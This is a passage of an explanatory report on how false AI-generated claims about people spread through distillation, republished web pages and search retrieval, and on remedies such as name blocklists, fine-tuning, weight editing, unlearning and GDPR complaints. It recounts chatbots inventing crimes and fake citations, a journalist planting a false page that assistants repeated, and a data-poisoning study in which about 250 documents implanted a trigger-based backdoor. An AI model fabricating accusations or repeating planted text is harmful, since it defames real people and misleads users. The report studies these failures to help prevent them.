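The method of distillation also matters. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to make a deliberate mistake, ending a list one item early in about 20 percent of answers. Students trained on the teachers' text made the mistake about as often as the teachers. With a common form of on-policy distillation, the rate rose by less than 0.05 percentage points in 42 training steps, although some students acquired the mistake when training lasted five times as long. With this method, each update to a word's probability depends on how likely the student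 already is to produce that word, so a mistake the student almost never makes becomes more frequent very slowly. A student that doesn't already associate Vrask with embezzlement would probably be slow to learn the claim this way.

In another of their tests, the teacher sometimes replaced a real ID in a list with a specific invented one. Students trained with a different form of on-policy distillation learned to deviate from the real ID, but not to produce the teacher's invented one. For claims about people, this is more like making up a new false claim than repeating the old one. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes something similar in factual questions, where students pick up a teacher's overconfidence and then invent their own answers.

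Borkar and colleagues found that memorised passages rarely pass to a student model that learns from its teacher's probabilities. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a comparable model trained without a teacher had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. Students trained on text the teacher generated inherited 2.7 times as many such passages. A student may also drop its teacher's errors. *The Oracle and The Prism* (2025) reports that a small model trained to explain recommendations often left out or corrected its teacher's false statements, but the evidence is a set of selected examples.

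Distillation would normally pass on a specific claim about Vrask only if the teacher model wrote about her, and synthetic exercises in mathematics or programming are unlikely to mention her. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reviews subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated text, such as a fondness for cats from lists of numbers. But that trait is a general preference rather than a fact about an individual. Distillation therefore seems more likely to pass on a habit of guessing than a particular accusation, unless the synthetic text includes biographies or answers about named people.

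Developers can reduce the risk by tying synthetic text to a source. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that bases every fact a model should memorise on a Wikipedia passage, because a teacher model writing freely can add claims that aren't in the source. Most private people have no Wikipedia article, so for someone like Vrask a developer would need to find another reliable source or train the student model to answer "I don't know".

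## Can AI-written falsehoods on the web be passed on to later models?

False claims can also reach later models through the public web. Someone publishes what an assistant wrote about a person, and another model later retrieves the page or trains on it. This is called web contamination. Developers don't select these claims themselves, and they may not know a model wrote them, as they would when training directly on another model's output.

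A false claim about Ottoline Vrask can pass from one model to the next in this way only if every step in the table succeeds.

| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| A model invents the claim | The model abstains |
| Someone publishes the answer | The user checks it first, or never shares it |
| A search index or training crawler collects the page | The site blocks crawlers |
| The page gets through filtering | A search engine ranks it too low, or a developer discards it as low-quality text |
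| A later model repeats the claim | The model finds a better page, or retains nothing from this one |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants give 1,000 people the false claim, one in 100 of them publishes it, and crawlers collect half of those pages. A search system can then find five false pages, and one is enough to make an answer wrong. If a developer's filters remove half of the five, and a model has a 2 percent chance of learning the claim from each remaining page, the next model has only about a 5 percent chance of learning it in training.

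Retrieval is also much faster than training. A search engine can pick up a new page within hours. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended in about May 2026, and the model's system card came out in September. If an assistant repeats a claim the day after it first appears online, the model can't have learned it in training.

### An article that nobody wrote

The best-documented example is an academic article credited to someone who didn't write it. This error is much less harmful than a false accusation of a crime, but it is easier to trace because scholars list their sources and databases index those lists.

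Ben Williamson is a journal editor who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh. In December 2025 he came across a manuscript that cited a 2021 article of his, "Education governance and datafication", which he had never written. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) explains that the citation looked plausible because he had published in the journal it named and researches all three topics in the title. When he searched for the title, he found a second version, dated 2022, in a different journal and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. The two have written together, but they never wrote that article either.

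More versions existed, with different co-authors, dates and journals. Science News Explores' *Don't trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn* reports that 42 papers had cited one version when Williamson looked it up, and the number later rose to at least 77. He suspects AI wrote most of the citing papers, though at least one appeared in a reputable journal.

The librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* how Google Scholar came to list the article. Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to papers it already has. When it finds no match, it can create a placeholder record labelled "citation", using only details from other papers' bibliographies. The record has no abstract and usually no link to the full text, but it still has a citation count. These records are useful for old books and other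 real works that aren't online. But an invented article gets the same kind of record, and once dozens of papers have cited it, it looks like a real article that is just hard to get hold of.

Google could avoid this by showing only references that it can match to an indexed work. Tay notes that two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to do so. He doubts that Google Scholar creates a record for every unmatched reference, and guesses that it does so only after several papers cite the same one. If he is right, an invented reference in a single paper would do little damage until other papers repeated it.

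Chatbots usually can't search Google Scholar directly because it blocks automated visitors, but they can find papers that cite the article. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the article, it said the article existed and linked to a page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the article as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

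The link in Tay's test is good evidence that retrieval carried the falsehood into the answer. Without a link, a chatbot's confirmation would prove much less, because a model can evidently describe a reference as real when nobody has ever published it. Jenna DeLuca, who oversees scientific integrity at the Society for Science, merged details from two real references into a fake one and searched for it on Google. The AI summary described it as a real article, although she had only just made it up.

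### Did authors copy the reference, or did models keep inventing it?

If authors copied the fabricated reference from each other's bibliographies, most versions should match down to the page numbers, whereas versions that models invented separately should share a theme but differ in their details. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026) examines 137 papers found through Google Scholar and Google, and finds duplicates in nearly 30 percent of cases. The versions recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and the author infers that models produce them in predictable patterns rather than at random.

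These figures suggest that both things happened, but duplicates and variants are both weaker evidence than they seem. DeLuca also found that a chatbot asked only to format a list of real references added false details. So if an author copies the Williamson reference and has a chatbot tidy the bibliography, the chatbot could introduce a new year or co-author, which would make the copy look like a separate invention.

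Models can also invent the same falsehood independently. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw about two fictional people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. They appear as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors in hundreds of AI-generated documents produced independently of each other, because models keep generating those names when asked for experts. Models could likewise generate the same made-up article title for a real education researcher, especially if the title consists of his usual keywords, but they are less likely to generate the same page range, such as 3515–3531.

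People can spread falsehoods by copying them without AI. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing, 2017) describes a made-up article that Elsevier, a large academic publisher, used only to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited it. Some researchers may have just left the sample in a template, but none can have read the article.

Tay found that some papers citing the Williamson and Piattoeva article were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He takes this as a sign that people may have started the error, but warns that the papers come from very poor sources whose dates may be wrong. The version Williamson found with Piattoeva's name on it is dated 2022, so a paper published in 2019 could hardly have cited it. Either the early papers cite a version with a different date, or their own dates are wrong.

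The 2026 study also includes two tests of chatbots. Its author asked ChatGPT about an invented reference. With web search off, ChatGPT called the reference genuine, but with search on, it identified it as nonexistent. In Tay's test, by contrast, search made an invented reference look real. ChatGPT also wrote that it builds references from learned patterns, but a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, as in Starbuck's case.

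For the other test, the author examined ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance. Of their references, 9.2 percent were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson and Piattoeva article. This is the closest the case comes to an exact recurrence, but its cause is unclear. The AI could have retrieved the reference from a paper that cites it, learned it in training, or invented it again.

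The most likely explanation is that copying spread the most common version and models produced many of the variants. Nobody has shown which model, if any, produced the first version.

### How many invented references reach print

Some false claims on the web have been traced to a language model. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a paper in a dental journal had cited a *Nature* article of his that doesn't exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that one of the paper's authors traced the error to a suggestion from a language model, which had garbled the details of a real preprint. The model's false claim about Cabanac had thus entered a journal and then a search index. The journal corrected the citation in March 2026.

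To estimate how many publications cite work that doesn't exist, Naddaf and Quill's news team at *Nature* worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. They randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 from five large publishers, used the software to rank them by risk, and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist, 22 were fine, and 13 were unclear. If the rate in the whole sample, 65 out of more than 4,000, held for all of the year's roughly 7 million publications, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. The true number is probably higher, because the software found some risk in a few hundred more papers that nobody checked by hand, and because smaller publishers have less money for checking.

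Other audits cover more papers. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used their own software to check 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers in artificial intelligence and computer security, then manually checked the 2,530 it flagged. They confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers. Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly* reports that the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University investigated over 136,000 academic articles.

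| Audit | Papers | Share with an invalid reference |
|---|---|---|
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Xu, Qiu and colleagues | AI and security, 2020–2024 (average) | 0.89% |
| Xu, Qiu and colleagues | AI and security, 2025 | 1.61% |
| *De Groene Amsterdammer* | Research in the Netherlands, 2023 | 0.07% |
| *De Groene Amsterdammer* | Research in the Netherlands, 2026 | 0.5% |

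The audits used different methods, so the increase within each one is more informative than the differences between them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. They also found that hallucinated references rose sharply after language models became widespread.

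Language models are probably the main reason for the increase in bad references, but they don't explain all of them. In the audit by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, the average rate for 2020 to 2024 was more than half the rate for 2025, and ChatGPT wasn't available for most of that period. People also help errors spread. In a survey by the same researchers, 41.5 percent of authors admitted to pasting in reference data without checking it, and 76.7 percent of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

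These audits probably miss many false claims about people. Xu, Qiu and colleagues compared only titles, so their software would accept a real title credited to the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found such a reference among the 30 it identified as hallucinated. The title and venue are real, but the reference names four prominent scholars who didn't write the paper. In another case, a journal's editors published an editorial that credited the higher education researcher Brendan Cantwell with an article that doesn't exist. He told Retraction Watch that he hadn't written it (*Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*).

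Academic publishing has people whose job is to stop such errors, but nobody does this for an ordinary web page about Vrask. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI flags roughly ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them.

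### When a denial becomes the source

A false claim can also spread because someone tries to correct it. In spring 2023, a California law professor asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. ChatGPT falsely included Jonathan Turley, a law professor in Washington, and cited a Washington Post article that doesn't exist, according to the Post's *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal and named a real law prof* (2023). In *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023), Turley points out that nobody had ever accused him, the class trip in the story never took place, and he had never taught at the university it named.

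Turley denied the claim in *USA Today* on Monday, 3 April. That week Will Oremus, a reporter at The Washington Post, gave the same prompt to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. ChatGPT no longer named Turley, but Bing did. It cited the article in which Turley denied the accusation, along with several sites that had summarised it. The Washington Post published its report on 5 April, so Bing answered at most two days after the denial, too soon for its model to have been trained on the article.

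Bing most likely took the claim from the denial, but the case is often wrongly treated as proof of this. Bing ran on GPT-4, which came from the same company as ChatGPT and may already have had some tendency to name Turley. To rule this out, someone would have had to ask Bing the question before the denial appeared, and no one is known to have done so. The prompt also asked for offenders, so an answer that no source supported a particular name would not have fitted the request.

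A denial almost has to repeat the accusation. Turley could hardly deny harassing anyone without putting his name and the word "harassment" in the same article, and journalists who covered the error had to do the same. A search system that ranks pages by how well they match a question would have ranked those articles highly for a question about law professors and harassment. Bing's model then apparently failed to identify the accusation in them as false.

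Court papers may be even easier to misread. A defamation complaint has to set out each false statement, often word for word, and the sentence that calls them false may be pages away, so a search system may retrieve a passage that contains only a name and a crime. News reports about the lawsuit, like the coverage of Starbuck's suit against Meta, add more web pages on which the name and the crime appear together.

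Denials seem to work better now, judging by Google's later AI Overviews about Ashley MacIsaac, which called the false claim an error, and by the paid version of ChatGPT in Tay's test. These are only a few answers about well-publicised errors, but they suggest that newer models are better at distinguishing a report of a false accusation from a report of a crime. A denial will probably work better if it calls the claim false in the same sentence that repeats it, because a search system is then less likely to separate the two.

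### Planting a false claim on purpose

None of these cases was a controlled test, because nobody chose what to publish or when. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, chose both when he posted an article on his personal website in February 2026. The article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", described a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked Germain first. He told Scientific American, for *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had heard people could change chatbots' answers just by publishing a blog post.

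ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both repeated his invented ranking. A computer security expert discussed the test in a blog post, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). According to an account that a reader posted under it, the assistants repeated the ranking about 24 hours after the page went up. Despite the post's title, such a short delay means that the assistants found the page by searching and had not trained on it.

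Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points to one reason Germain could persuade a chatbot so easily. Hardly anyone searches for hot dog eating by technology journalists, so his page had almost no competition. He would probably have found it much harder to persuade a chatbot that he had won an Olympic medal, because it could have found official results.

Private people, like the hot dog contest and unlike the Olympics, have little written about them online. Vrask has two pages, and neither mentions her private life. If a hostile neighbour published a false page titled "Ottoline Vrask's embezzlement conviction", it might be the only page that matched a question about her criminal record. However, Germain's claim was harmless, and assistants may be more careful with an accusation of a crime that only one personal website reports. His test can't show whether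 they are. It would be hard to repeat the test ethically with an accusation against a real person, but a researcher could use an invented one.

The false ranking may not have lasted long. The reader's comment of 25 February under Schneier's post is an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that describes Germain's article as deliberately fake. By then many news sites had covered the test. A neighbour's page about Vrask would get no such coverage, so the next search would probably find that page and nothing to contradict it.

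### Can a model learn the falsehood in training?

Retrieval can explain all of the cases so far. It is much harder to show that a later model learned a false claim from AI-written pages, because outsiders can't search the training data and the same claim may also be online. Xu, Qiu and colleagues warn that future models trained on papers with invented references may reproduce them, but they did not test this.

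Tay doubts that this happens much. He argues that invented references make up far too small a share of the training data to influence a model reliably, though he says he has seen no study that tests the idea. His argument is partly supported by the low counts, since Xu, Qiu and colleagues confirmed only about one invalid reference in every 3,000, and most invented references probably appear in only a few papers.

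But a claim's share of all training text isn't quite the right measure, because when someone asks about Williamson's work on education governance, the false title competes mainly with the titles of his real articles on the subject. If more than 100 papers cite the false article and only 30 cite a real one, the false title has appeared more often in the model's training data. However, in Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 reproduced papers' details almost word for word only when the papers had more than roughly 1,000 citations. A model trained on 100 copies of the false Williamson reference might reproduce the title and his name but guess the journal and year. It would then produce still more variants, which would be very hard to tell apart from fresh inventions.

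The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that models can learn an error from the web. But no language model wrote the phrase, so we can infer little from it about how often later models learn AI-written claims about people.

Experiments on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants harmful text in training data, suggest that a small number of pages can be enough to change a model's output. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish whenever a prompt included a rare trigger phrase. The documents contained that phrase followed by gibberish. The number needed stayed about the same even when a model trained on far more ordinary text.

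This result doesn't show what happens with an ordinary falsehood. The researchers wrote all 250 documents to teach one simple response, and nothing else in the training data linked the trigger to anything different. Web pages that repeat a false claim about someone use different words and often sit beside accurate pages, and the model would have to learn a fact it can use to answer many questions. A false claim about a private person is also unlikely to appear on anywhere near 250 pages. Like the trigger, though, Vrask's name is rare, and there are few other pages to offset the false ones, so she may be easier to misrepresent in this way than a celebrity.

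It is also unclear what a model learns from a denial. From the sentence "Ottoline Vrask never embezzled harbour funds", it learns to expect "embezzled" near her name and "never" before "embezzled". If it learns the link between her name and the crime more strongly than the denial, it could later claim that she embezzled the funds. A developer could test this by training three copies of a small model on different texts about an invented person. One copy's texts would contain only denials, another's the plain accusation, and the third's neither. The developer would then ask all three the same neutral question with search switched off.

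## Does correcting one model also correct the next?

A developer who accepts that a claim about someone is false can change the product, the model's weights, or the text that future models will learn from. Changing the product is usually quickest. The last column of the table covers the case where the developer trains the next model from scratch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place | With a newly trained model |
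|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Which questions and answers get through | The model | Works if the developer keeps it |
| System instruction | What the model reads before each conversation | The model | Works if the developer keeps it and the new model follows it |
| Search grounding | What the model reads before an answer | The model, and any answer given without a search | Works if the product still searches |
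| Fine-tuning | The weights | The source documents | Lost, unless the examples go into the new training data |
| Weight editing | A small part of the weights | The source documents, and often related claims | Lost |
| Unlearning | The weights | The source documents, and often traces of the claim | Lost |
| Removing or adding documents | Future training text | The current model | Can carry over |

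If the developer instead continues training the old weights, as the Apertus team did, the new model starts with any correction made to those weights, though further training may weaken it.

### Blocking the name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to print certain names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. OpenAI has since explained to four Canadian privacy regulators how such a block works. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company adds a person's verified details, such as the name, to a blocklist, and filters then look for those details in users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

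Brian Hood's case shows how long a filter can last. ChatGPT falsely described Hood, an Australian local politician who helped expose a bribery scandal, as having gone to prison for it. In spring 2023, when he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this. About a month after he threatened to sue, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT failed when given his name. When Hood dropped the case in early 2024, The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* reported that OpenAI had corrected the description of his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older version return an error message.

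But at the end of 2024, Entrepreneur asked ChatGPT about Hood and got an error message again. Either OpenAI had extended the block to the newer version, or the correction had never covered every version that people used. OpenAI had replaced the models behind ChatGPT in the meantime, so a block on his name evidently stayed in place through at least one change of model. The error message didn't show whether the newer models might still make the false claim. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT’s Mysterious Name Block Raises Censorship Concerns* reports that the error seemed to occur only in ChatGPT's web interface. If so, other companies' apps built on the same models may have had no such protection.

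Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reports that Hood's lawyer confirmed a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, reports that Hood never sued and gave up mainly because of the cost.

The block also had a drawback for Hood, because an assistant that can't print his name can't tell anyone that he was the whistleblower. Turley and Zittrain are law professors who have written a great deal, and a student using ChatGPT to work on an article that names either of them could have run into the same error. Entrepreneur also mentions that the technology site Ars Technica suggested attackers could exploit the blocks. Someone might, for instance, put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

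A filter of this kind also affects namesakes, because it matches a string of letters rather than a person. ChatGPT could not discuss anyone called David Mayer until OpenAI lifted the block on that name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* describes this change as the quiet repair of a glitch. ChatGPT then answered that the name could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant, which would have been a reasonable answer from the start.

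OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it considers namesakes when it reviews a request. It can also now block a single detail about a public figure without blocking accurate ones. This would have been much better for Hood than an error message.

Starbuck's suit against Meta concerns a similar block. He alleged that Meta's chatbot kept making false claims about him for months after he complained, and that Meta then "fixed" the problem by removing his name from its written answers entirely (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). He said this didn't work, because the assistant still showed his name in news stories and users could then ask for more about him. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised publicly and acknowledged that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

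No court tested the allegations. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum, according to 報新聞, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias and hallucinations.

### Telling the model what to say

A system instruction is text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It could tell the model not to discuss whether Ottoline Vrask has a criminal record, or to say that she has none. This restricts the assistant less than a filter does, because it can still discuss her work, and the developer can add enough context to avoid affecting answers about other people called Vrask. Microsoft's fixed reply about Martin Bernklau, which explained the error and cleared him, had a similar effect, though it may have used a different mechanism.

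But the instruction has to mention the accusation in order to forbid it, and users sometimes get assistants to reveal their instructions. The instruction also takes up space in every conversation, though the vast majority have nothing to do with Vrask, so a developer can't handle thousands of people this way. The developer can copy the instruction to a new model, but has to check whether the new model follows it as reliably as the old one did.

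### Letting the assistant search

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons. It also correctly gave his home town and number of sons. He complained to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, in March 2025, with the help of noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings data protection cases.

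By then, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT had begun to search the internet when asked who a person was, and no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI told the press that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (Lomas, 2025) describes the change as including an update to the underlying model. If OpenAI changed the model and added search at about the same time, either could have caused the improvement.

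noyb worries that the false claim may remain inside the model. It points out that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so a false answer could itself become training text. Holmen could be sure that the claim was gone, it argues, only if OpenAI retrained the entire model.

There is some reason to doubt that the model had stored this particular claim. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and that ChatGPT had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect" (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb also searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder. Both findings are more consistent with a model making up a new story each time than with one repeating a story it had learned. noyb acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced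 the answer about his sons.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports failed attempts to reproduce the false claim with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. This is weak evidence that the models had no tendency to make it. The Decoder doesn't report how often it asked or whether the assistants could search, and a few attempts can easily miss a claim that a model makes only occasionally. noyb said the answer could be reproduced in other accounts, but it shared no evidence of this and released only one screenshot of the conversation.

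Switching search off and asking the same question many times would separate the effect of search from that of the model itself, but no one has reported doing this for Holmen. The results would also be harder to interpret now, because news about the complaint has put his name beside the word "murder" on many web pages, and a recent model may have learned both the claim and that it is false.

OpenAI now uses search to address individual complaints. It told the Canadian regulators that when someone asks for a correction, it can nudge its models to search the web before answering questions about that person. OpenAI asserted that this effectively deals with the risk. It probably works well for someone with an accurate page that is easy to find, but much less well for someone as thinly documented as Vrask, and it could do harm if the search brings up a namesake. The regulators noted that ChatGPT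 doesn't always search, so search did not fully address their concerns about accuracy.

### Fine-tuning on the correct answer

Unlike filters, instructions and search, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It trains the finished model a little further, in this case on questions about the person paired with correct answers. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order fine-tuning in Holmen's case. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may try fine-tuning once it has confirmed an error, and that it uses the blocklist instead if fine-tuning isn't technically possible.

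A model may learn a correction only in the form it saw. In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. If corrections work the same way, a model that has learned to answer "no" when asked whether Vrask embezzled harbour funds might still give her name when asked who did. The developer would need examples that ask about the claim in several ways, in every language users are likely to try.

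The main advantage of fine-tuning over the other ways of changing weights is that the developer can reuse the training examples. If the developer adds them to the next model's post-training, the correction may carry over.

### Editing the weights

Researchers have also tried to change one fact inside a model without general retraining. A well-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. It treats one part of a layer as a kind of lookup table. The model takes a list of numbers that represents the name (the key, k) and multiplies it by a large grid of weights (W) to get a list of numbers that represents something about the person (the value, v). To correct a claim about Vrask, a developer would take four steps.

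1. Find the layer. The researchers scrambled the name inside the model, then restored one internal state at a time to see which of them brought the original answer back. The middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the name.
2. Compute the key by running the model on several texts that mention Vrask and averaging the numbers that enter W.
3. Search for a value that makes the model give the correct answer, with a penalty for changing its general picture of who she is.
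4. Change W just enough to turn the key into the new value.

The last step has an exact formula:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs as little as possible. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v, as intended. But the edit also changes the output for any other key, m, by the same correction multiplied by uᵀm / uᵀk. If Odette Vrask's key is similar enough to Ottoline's that this fraction is 0.4, Odette gets 40 percent of the correction. An edit meant to clear Ottoline could therefore partly clear Odette, who did embezzle the funds in the earlier example.

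In their main test, Meng and colleagues replaced thousands of facts about people and other subjects with false claims in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one essentially every time with the original wording, and 96 percent of the time when the researchers rephrased it. On related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75 percent of the time, down from 78 percent before the edit.

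Those are good results for a single edit in a small model, but the old answer can remain in a model that now favors the new one. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from another small model, GPT-J, then tried to recover them by looking for traces in the model's intermediate layers and by asking rephrased questions. Their short list of candidate answers included the deleted one up to 38 percent of the time.

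An edit also needs a specific false claim to replace, so it suits claims that the model makes consistently, such as attributing a namesake's crime to someone. If the model invents a different crime each time, as ChatGPT may have done with Holmen, there is no single claim to replace.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model without putting a new fact in its place. In one common approach, the developer reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the unwanted text less likely, while training it on other text to preserve the rest of what it has learned.

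Removing a model's information about one person is hard because it overlaps with its information about other people. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues built a test called RWKU around 200 famous people. It checks whether a model can no longer reproduce facts about each person and whether it can still reproduce closely related facts. They found it difficult to remove the targeted facts without damaging the related ones.

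The forgetting can also be shallow. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models after unlearning, retrained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. For facts learned in pretraining, this restored 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The facts had apparently stayed in the weights, and the models had only stopped giving them. Developers often fine-tune a released model again, so a claim that seemed to be gone could return by accident.

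All of these experiments changed or removed true facts, often about well-documented subjects. Their results may not apply well to a false claim about a private person, which a model might produce without having learned it from any text. Making "embezzled" less likely after Vrask's name doesn't train the model to abstain, so it may well produce a different false accusation, such as arson.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that what it calls "reverse-training" isn't currently feasible. Every training step depends on all the earlier ones, so one document's influence spreads across billions of weights, and the company has no record of which document changed which weight. This is a good argument against trying to remove a document's influence exactly, but a less convincing one against trying to suppress a single claim, which is all the editing and unlearning experiments tried to do.

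Neither kind of change can transfer to a newly trained model. The edit to W was computed for one grid of weights, and the new model has a different grid, in which Vrask has a different key. The developer would have to find the claim again and compute a new edit.

### Changing the documents

Removing a false page or publishing an accurate one does not change a model that has finished training. It can improve search results within days, and it is the only remedy that can affect the next model without any work on that model's weights.

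Even after a website corrects a false article, the developer may still hold the old copy. The Canadian regulators noted that OpenAI's raw training data, collected over many years, probably includes pages that their owners have since updated or taken down. OpenAI keeps this data for as long as it needs it to train successive models. Developers could discard older copies when a page changes, much as the Apertus team discards them when a site opts out of crawling.

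An accurate new page may not correct the next model either. OpenAI now masks the names of private individuals in its training text. If Vrask publishes a page about her blameless career, the next model may be trained on a copy with her name masked. That protects her privacy but also prevents the model from learning the correction.

OpenAI also removes people's personal data from future training data on request. In a Dutch case that Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed in May 2025, the company promised to filter a complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs (*Record of Amicable Resolution*, 2025). OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person, so it can search for something specific, such as an email address, but this won't find every passage about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

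When a claim is fabricated in the strict sense, there is no false page to filter out, and removing the accurate pages could make the problem worse. If OpenAI removes the two pages about Ottoline Vrask and keeps the 2,000 about Odette Vrask, who went to court, the next model may attribute Odette's court case to Ottoline. But if "Ottoline" never appears beside "Vrask" in the training data, the model may instead fail to recognize the name and decline to answer. No known study has tested which happens more often.

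### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on Article 5(1)(d), under which a company must take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

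OpenAI's account of what it can do about false claims has changed. In 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT got a public figure's birthday wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. By 2026 it was telling the Canadian regulators about fine-tuning, prompted searches and blocks on single details. It still doesn't promise that a model will never repeat an error, and the regulators accepted that such a guarantee may be almost impossible.

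For any of these remedies, OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* requires proof of identity, links to the chats in question and detailed reasons why the information is wrong. The company judges accuracy from what the person sends and can't independently investigate disputed facts, so someone falsely accused of a crime may have to find evidence that something never happened. The Canadian regulators added that OpenAI won't correct or block information unless it can verify that the information relates to the person asking, and that the company gave them no figures on how often it can verify this.

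Lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. noyb argues that the GDPR covers what a company processes internally as well as what it shows to users, so filtering a false claim out of the output isn't enough. OpenAI says its models don't store copies of the information they learned from. Hamburg's data protection authority argued similarly in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, and that people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of the product built around it. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined to adopt a general rule. It left regulators to judge each model by how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

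If the weights contain the claim, a filter leaves inaccurate data in place and the company may have to change the model. If they don't, stopping the output may be enough. The dispute matters most for claims that a model has learned and would repeat. If a model invents a new crime for Holmen each time someone asks, it is hard to say which inaccurate data the weights contain, even though every answer is inaccurate.

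No European regulator is known to have settled the question in Holmen's case. The Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of ChatGPT, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that a court in Rome annulled that decision in March 2026.

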